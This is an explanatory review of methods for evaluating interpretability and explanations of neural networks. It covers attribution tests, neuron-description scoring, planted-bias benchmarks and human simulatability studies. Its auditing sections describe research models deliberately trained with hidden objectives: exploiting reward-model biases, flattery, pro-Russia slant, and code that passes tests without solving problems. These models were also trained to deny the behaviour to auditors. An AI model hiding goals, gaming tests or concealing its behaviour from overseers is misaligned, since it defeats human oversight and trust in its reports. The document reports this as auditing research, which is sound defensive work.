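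Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of features for each set size n, up to about 80% of all features, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset. Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and methods such as integrated gradients for measuring the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. That network was close to linear, with each word adding to the score regardless of its context.

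Results on larger image classifiers are less encouraging. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) ran the test on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. When they removed scattered single pixels, every method's correlation was in the bottom tenth of the scale, probably because random pixels come from all over the image, so one set's total attribution hardly differs from another's. Removing tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised the scores to about 30% of the scale. Occlusion with the same tiles scored perfectly when few tiles were missing, but only because its map was then identical to the measurement. Beyond about 2,000 missing pixels, their own method, which adds noise inside the network and estimates how much information each region has to supply, scored best.

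Unlike the deletion and insertion curves, Sensitivity-n accounts for the gaps between attributions, but it still ignores their overall scale. Schinagl's two maps from the previous section, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, would get identical correlations because the middle value in each is halfway between the other two.

### Network Dissection

Researchers can also make direct measurements on a network's internal parts. Gilpin and colleagues describe tests of a whole layer, which feed the layer's activations to a simple classifier and measure how well the classifier does on a new problem, such as telling bird species apart. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a test for single units. They collected images labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

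A unit in an image classifier produces a coarse grid of activations for each image. Bau and colleagues find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They enlarge each grid to the size of its image, mark the region above that level, and compare it with the labelled region for each concept. The score is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

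They add up both counts over all the relevant images before dividing. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit is labeled with the one that has the highest IoU.

That threshold is low but well above chance. If the unit's region and the labelled region each contain 100 pixels, they need to share only 8, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the images would have an IoU of about 0.0025.

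In one of two checks on the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that activated each unit most and asked whether the label described most of them. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures.

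The other check could have undermined the whole method. If a network spreads its concepts evenly over all directions, a single unit is no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. To test this, Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units of one layer with a random rotation, which loses no information because the next layer could undo it. The number of distinct concepts that the layer detected fell by 80%, so the score measured a property of the individual units that random mixtures mostly lack.

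A low score is harder to interpret, because the unit may respond to nothing in particular or to something that has no label in the collection. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units pass the threshold even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues found the most interpretable, and that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that matching a labelled concept does not always coincide with being interpretable to people.

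### Descriptions of neurons

Descriptions in ordinary language are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activation on every word of ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

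A description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It has perfect *recall*, because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but low *precision*, because it also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

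*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8, on new sentences. Some sentences contained words that fitted the description, and others contained words that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. The correlation between the new scores and the original ones was −0.1, which is partly to be expected because every description in the sample already had a high score.

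Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of passages. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". A tester can expose the error only with a passage that contains "2001", and five random passages will almost never include one, so the description can get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

### Can these scores tell a right description from a wrong one?

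Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examine this question for 18 scores. They start with a neuron that is active only on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot separate "pet" from "dog". Only IoU gives the correct description the best score outright.

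They turned this example into two tests, which both start from the correct labels for a neuron. One deletes half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests, and they required only a very small fall, on at least 90% of neurons. The five scores that passed were IoU, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and ordinary correlation.

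Network Dissection's score is therefore sound in this respect. The score that Bills and colleagues used is also a correlation, but it is computed on a mixture of top and random passages. With that sampling, it detected the extra labels on only 60% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose correct description was known, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing of neuron and description scores higher than every incorrect one, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version reached 0.66.

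Similar scores are still in use. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activate the neuron. The average accuracy was 87% for a network designed to keep few neurons active at once and 67% for an ordinary network of the same width. This score is a form of balanced accuracy, which weights active and inactive cases equally and which failed the extra-labels test.

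For example, suppose a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of its matches are wrong, yet its balanced accuracy is 99.95%, and ten silent examples chosen at random would include one of the mistakes only about 1% of the time. The difference between the two networks may well be real, since both were tested the same way. But we can't conclude from the 87% that the descriptions are precise unless the silent examples were close to the active ones.

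An accurate description can also fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 features that experts had described by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and "plural nouns" appeared 101 times. On average, a reader of a description would still have the equivalent of about seven features to choose from.

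McCann proposes a score based on similar features. A judge reads a description of one feature, then two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature. The judge has to pick the text that activates the described feature. This test would catch a description that is equally true of both features, but it would take roughly 32 times the resources of an ordinary test, and McCann has not yet run it. Another proposal, which needs fewer resources, divides each score by the number of features with the same description. That seems too harsh, because a model may really have 100 features that respond to plural nouns, and a true description of one of them would lose 99% of its score.

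Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a rule could do without the description. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit. On Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, the software had marked 3.6 words on average in passages where the feature was silent and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, once Chen told it how many the silent passages had, was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models. (Both figures are balanced accuracies.)

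The data from Bills and colleagues contain a similar clue, because the files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every word in those passages and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of 0.23 with the real activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's guesses, which were made from the descriptions without seeing the passages' order.

The language models may not have used these clues. When Chen redid the marks so that counting them was useless, the counting rule's score fell to 50%, while the score of Llama 3.1, the only original judge Chen could run again, hardly changed. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. But a score of 84% means little on its own if a rule that ignores the description can get 97%.

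Chen's better control was to swap descriptions between features. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model's guesses had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it read the right description, and 0.01 when it read another feature's. The descriptions contained information about when those 49 features were active, but far from all of it.

An accurate description of a feature may still be about something the network never learned. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), researchers have fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with random, untrained weights, and in several settings the features scored similarly to features from trained models. An untrained network still turns different words into different numbers, so some of its features will respond to particular words, and a judge can describe those features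 correctly.

Determining whether the network uses a feature requires a separate test, activation patching. Huang and colleagues applied it to neurons in GPT-2. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one it has on a prompt about a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had the roles suggested by their descriptions.

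## The view that an explanation must reveal a planted bias

Activation patching can show whether a network uses a neuron, but only after someone has guessed what the neuron might be for. In the bias tests that Gilpin and colleagues describe, experimenters plant the bias themselves, so they already know part of what an explanation should reveal.

People also want explanations largely so that they can find hidden dependences. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of its images, and far more of its patients have cancer, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. Anyone who suspects this can erase the timestamp and see whether the output changes. Explanations are most valuable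 when nobody suspects a problem, but then nobody can tell whether an attribution map that shows no problem is right or has missed one. Experimenters who add the timestamp themselves can tell whether the map has missed it.

Researchers who know which bias was planted also don't need to judge maps by their appearance. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image, and its developers presented it as an improvement because its maps are cleaner and easier to read. Zhou and colleagues point out that it isn't clear a correct map should be smooth.

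The hard part is making sure that the network depends on the planted feature. The network can learn to use a feature in its training data, but it may not, because training rewards only correct answers, however the network reaches them.

### Captions on photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors and the captioned-picture test that the survey gives as its example. To find the vector for "striped", they run a network on pictures of striped things and on random pictures, and record the activations in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing to the striped side. They then calculate how fast the score for a class, such as "zebra", rises as the activations move in that direction:

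S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for the picture x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class score. The *TCAV score* is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and drop the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

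For the test, they wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on a set with a different level of noise. At a noise level of 0.3, each photograph had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", in place of the right caption. High accuracy on photographs without captions meant a network was using the picture.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one trained on captions that were always right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level in the captions, so networks used the picture more when the captions were less reliable. The TCAV score for the picture followed the same pattern, staying high for cabs and rising for cucumbers.

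The cab result shows that a network can ignore a perfectly reliable clue, so planting one does not ensure that the network uses it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check on photographs without captions is only approximate. A network could use the caption when there is one and the picture when there isn't, just as the toy model uses b when a is missing.

Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people attribution maps of these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The maps informed people poorly, but this doesn't establish that the maps were wrong, because people may have misread them.

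### Two networks trained on the same pictures

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, scored the maps directly. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting an object, such as a dog or a backpack, into a scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. The images cover every combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, using the same images.

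They then checked what each network depended on. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is what guessing would give, and left the scene network's accuracy at about 95%. Replacing the scenes with grey did the reverse. Nobody knows exactly how much attribution a pasted dog should get in either network, but it should clearly get more in the object network. The *model contrast score* measures this:

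model contrast = (average attribution of the object in the object network) − (average attribution of the object in the scene network)

In a finer version of the test, every bamboo forest had a dog, and the number of other scene types with dogs varied from none to all nine. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a useful clue, and removing it lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had a dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. A good explanation method should give the dog less importance as more scene types have dogs.

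Concept activation vectors did best on both versions, closely followed by GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer. The other methods' results changed much less from one network to another. The maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, barely changed, and the outline of the dog stayed visible in them whether or not the dog affected the network's prediction.

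Yang and Kim also compared maps of the same network on different images. They made a dog-like patch that barely changed the scene network's outputs and added it to scenes. Most methods, except GradCAM and the plain gradient, gave that part of the image much more attribution in over 80% of cases after the patch was added. The plain gradient did badly on the model contrast score, though, so the choice between methods depends partly on which mistake matters more. These tests measure only false positives, meaning unimportant features that get too much attribution, and not how often a method misses something important.

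Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails on these simple pictures will probably fail on harder ones, but that passing doesn't guarantee correct maps of ordinary photographs.

Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network could ignore a dog even if the dog predicts the scene, because the scene already gives the answer. The fall from 97% to 78% is good evidence that Yang and Kim's network did use the dog, but the design doesn't guarantee that another network would. Zhou and colleagues found a clear case of this problem in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 dataset, where the background always matched the label, "dog" or "bird". Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

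### Forcing a network to use a watermark

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original content of the pictures useless for predicting the labels before they plant anything. Suppose they have a test set of 100 photographs of common terns and 100 of Forster's terns, and they toss a coin to label each photograph "positive" or "negative". About 50 photographs of each species get each label. A network that tells the species apart perfectly and calls every common tern positive will be right about 100 times out of 200. No other rule based on the original photographs will beat 50% on average, because the coin tosses are unrelated to what the photographs show.

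The experimenters now add a watermark to every positive photograph. A network that labels 95% of new test photographs correctly is almost certainly using the watermark, because the chance of getting at least 190 out of 200 coin tosses right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The labels need not be completely random. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one, then

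highest expected accuracy without the watermark = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.8, a network can reach 80% accuracy by recognising the bird alone, so one with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark for some of its answers, though it may also be using the bird. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate how much credit the watermark should get. In a network with perfect accuracy, the watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if the network would otherwise be guessing, and from 80% to 100% if it already uses the bird. These gains average 35 percentage points, out of a total gain of 50, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit, and more if the network recognises the birds less well than it could. At r = 0.5, the watermark should get all of the credit.

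A network may also use the *absence* of a watermark. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network can classify a picture as negative because the top is empty. A map that highlights the empty top is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere a watermark could have been, and criticise earlier tests for counting only the mark that is in the picture.

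### Which attribution methods found it

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with random labels. They marked the positive pictures in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks reached over 95% test accuracy. Nearly all the attribution in those networks' maps should fall in the altered region.

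None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the picture. A map of random scores would have put about 40% there. The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark than the lack of one, so they could mislead a user about why a network gave a negative answer.

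SHAP did better on watermarks when the text was larger, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. SHAP's dependence on large text is a serious weakness, because people can often spot a large watermark unaided and need the most help with faint ones. As training went on and networks relied more on the planted feature, only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed a steady rise in attribution. In most other cases, the rise was slight or hard to distinguish from noise.

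Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. As an explanation, the attention weights gave almost no sign that the network was using the articles.

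*Rationale models* did much better. In these, one part of the network selects some words and another part classifies the review from those words alone. They selected articles almost perfectly, partly because the classifier can't be accurate unless the selection includes at least one article. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half didn't. A rationale model trained by reinforcement learning missed some of the informative articles and selected uninformative ones instead, so its selections would have given a reader the right general idea but some wrong details.

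Reassigning the labels proves that a network uses something in the planted region, but not that it uses all of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with planted objects in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge. It would therefore be wrong to penalise an attribution map for ignoring part of a watermark. The score that Zhou and colleagues use for images penalises only attribution outside the region, so it avoids this mistake.

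Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they would know exactly which pixels count. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. On this network, DeepSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, found the right pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it. Zhang and colleagues admit that a hand-built network doesn't fully resemble one that has learned from data.

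### Auditing games

A language model's planted bias is usually a habit or a goal, so a map has no region of the input to highlight. Researchers instead ask an investigator to describe the bias in words. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed this as a way to check whether audits work, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

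Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting biases in *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training. This goal produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To succeed, auditors had to name the goal behind the habits, and three of the four human teams did.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data helped the agents most. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so these results may overstate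 the agent's ability.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the earlier interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Without access to that data, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools and 12% to 15% of the time with natural-language autoencoders. This is a substantial improvement, but most attempts still failed, and the result comes from one target model.

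### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of targets, with 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter the user or agree with users who are wrong. Others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, or write programs that pass a set of tests without solving the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour to a version of Llama 3.3 through either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker or stronger form of this training. Before any audit, they tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama.

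The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool, or 896 investigations per tool.

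A list of ten common faults will sometimes include the right one by luck, so success rates are less informative than a tool's *uplift*, the improvement over the same agent without the tool. *Uplift* is now a common measure for interpretability tools, although *Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions whether it carries over to behaviours that nobody planted. Wrong guesses don't lower the score, so a tool that led the agent to one correct answer and nine wrong ones would get full marks, whereas BAM mainly counts false positives.

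With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without any access to the model's internals. In this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 openings for pieces of text, the target model continues each one as if completing a document, and the agent reads the results. Two similar tools reached 51.6% and 53.2%. In the first, a helper model writes the beginnings of the target's answers. In the second, it sets up conversations and the target invents the user's next message.

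Five other tools read or altered the target's activations:

| Tool | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A second language model describes the target's activations in words | Joint strongest of the five: better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards confession | Pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with admitting the behaviour | Joint strongest of the five: better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours |
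| Sparse autoencoder | Lists the learned features that are active while the target processes set questions | Little benefit on any group of models |
| Logit lens | Turns a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word | Little benefit on any group of models |
| Steering towards honesty | Pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | Harmful: 22.3% success overall |

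These tools helped on only some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that results depend on how a behaviour was trained in. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models, agents found racial biases more often than age biases.

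The amount and variety of material that a tool gathers seems to matter at least as much as whether it reads activations, so these results don't show that looking inside a model is less useful than talking to it. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle gave the agent a fixed report on 50 set questions, and the agent could not apply them to its own conversations. The helper models took hints from the agent and produced up to 100 new inputs at a time. When the agent had to write its own text openings, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone.

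### Why agents fail to use good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigation. They either gave a language model a batch of the tool's outputs and asked for ten guesses, or gave a judge the answer and asked whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three causes.

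In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the target to continue a piece of text, the agent never did. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. One tool supplied summaries of earlier conversations between the target and an automatic tester called Petri. With these summaries, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty had a similar effect, because the steered models often reported faults they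 did not have.

Finally, an agent with the right evidence must still think of the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the features listed from the sparse autoencoder included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature is closely related to the hidden behaviour, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries correctly described the planted behaviour, in which the model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

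Sometimes an explanation does lead the agent to the planted bias. One group of models had a planted scepticism of AI regulation that appeared only when they discussed specific laws. When the agent could only chat with one of these models, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the helper-model tools.

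The gap makes a failed audit ambiguous, because the explanation may have been wrong or the agent may not have known how to use a correct one. There is no such ambiguity when a map puts most of its attribution outside a watermark. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, in which case a tool's score could rise without any change in the tool.

One way around the problem is to give the agent a hypothesis in plain words. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a language model describe its own planted behaviours. In their runs on AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Because these figures come from their own runs, the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% that Sheshadri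 and colleagues reported. With the add-on, a copy of the model from the original auditing game described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2 without it, but never mentioned the goal of pleasing reward models that lay behind them.

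## The view that an explanation must help people predict the model

Some researchers judge every explanation as they would an auditing tool, by whether an investigator can use its output. On this view, explanations are meant for people, so one that doesn't help its readers predict the network better has failed, whatever its other scores. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a full list of a network's weights, which is perfectly faithful but hardly helps a person predict anything.

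A reader who has only the occlusion scores for the toy model f = max(a, b) + 0.5c would expect almost no change when a and b are both missing, although the output falls by 1. Knowing the rule "the larger of a and b, plus half of c" would let the reader predict every case correctly.

Testers can check a prediction against the network's actual output, so they don't need to know the true explanation. They can also score very different kinds of explanation on the same scale. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) use prediction to compare highlighted words with written reasons, neither of which produces outputs that can be checked against the network's.

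### Approval is not use

Herman's warning about persuasive systems applies when researchers ask people whether an explanation looks reasonable, because people can approve of a persuasive explanation as easily as an accurate one. Gilpin and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about pictures and justifies its answers with text and highlighted regions. The justifications did well in evaluations of user trust and explanation quality, although the system produces them after choosing its answer.

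Rating questions can also be very weak. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found many studies that only asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they thought something was explainable. Other studies asked people to choose between the new method and an alternative with grammatical errors or obvious flaws in its logic.

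Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use:

| Level | Who does what | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do their real job, such as diagnosing patients, with the explanations | When researchers have a particular use in mind and can afford the experiment |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output | When experts are hard to recruit, or the question is a general one |
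| Functionally-grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, stands in for quality | When experiments with people have already validated the property, the method is immature, or such experiments would be unethical |

Deletion curves and IoU scores belong to the bottom row, so on this view someone still has to show that a better score makes an explanation more useful. Involving people isn't enough to show this, because the middle row includes asking them which of two explanations they think is better.

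### How to test whether people can predict a model

A model is *simulatable* when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In *forward simulation*, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the input. (Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed asking people what they would change to get a different output, which is harder to run on a large scale.)

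These tests are easy to get wrong. LIME's explanations usually include the predicted probability, so a person who sees one beside the input it explains can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested people only on inputs whose explanations they had not seen, and compared their results with how well people did without explanations. They required a prediction for every input, so that a method whose explanations apply to very few inputs would not benefit from people skipping the rest. They also chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, because otherwise a person could do well by ignoring the network and giving the correct label.

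In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Over 39 sessions, they made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of network, one that classified film reviews and one that estimated people's incomes from census records.

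Without explanations, people correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. Showing people a similar known case, called a prototype, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 10 points, with about the same margin. None of the other eighteen comparisons showed a clear effect. About one in twenty would look clear by chance alone, so even these two gains are tentative. People also saw the test items twice, and no group repeated them without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

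Anchor, a method that looks for words that are enough to determine the output, gave only the word "bittersweet" as the reason for a positive rating. This explanation gave people no basis for predicting how the network would rate the altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet".

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the system's reasons. On the census records, a display that combined four methods got the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved people's accuracy by only 0.3 points. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings may have contained some information, but nobody could have used them to pick a good method.

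### People who understood the model and missed its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups of about 250 had help from a simple linear model, and a fifth group had no model. The four groups differed only in whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and in whether people saw the whole formula or only its predictions. The predictions, once rounded, were the same for all four groups.

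People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Yet the eight-feature formula was a perfect explanation by any fidelity test, since it is the model itself.

Better understanding didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average. The last apartment was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and priced the apartment too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

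Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people were overwhelmed by the numbers and so missed the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Adding a note only works if someone already knows which cases are unusual.

I would not read this as a reason to hide formulas from people.

But the result is evidence against judging an explanation only by whether it helps people predict the model. Seeing the formula helped people simulate the two-feature model, but across both versions it made them worse at catching a serious mistake. Whether understanding a model helps depends on the task, which is a good argument for testing explanations on real tasks when practical.

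### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose, which makes it more important to check whether the explanations people approve of also help them predict the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible but misleading about the model, because a reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered no.

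To measure this, they had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. People then decided what answer the explanation implied for each follow-up, or that it implied none. The main score is

precision = (follow-ups where the model's answer matches the reader's inference) / (follow-ups where the reader can infer an answer)

A second score, *generality*, is higher when an explanation covers more varied follow-ups. On general-knowledge questions, precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a check, the experimenters made models justify answers the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

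Chen, Zhong and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.02. Different raters' scores correlated at 0.38, so careless rating can't explain the result. The researchers conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make the explanations any more predictive.

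A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the reader would have done with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that control. Five language models act as readers and predict another model's answer to a follow-up question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

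NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 0.3. A negative NSG means that the explanations mislead.

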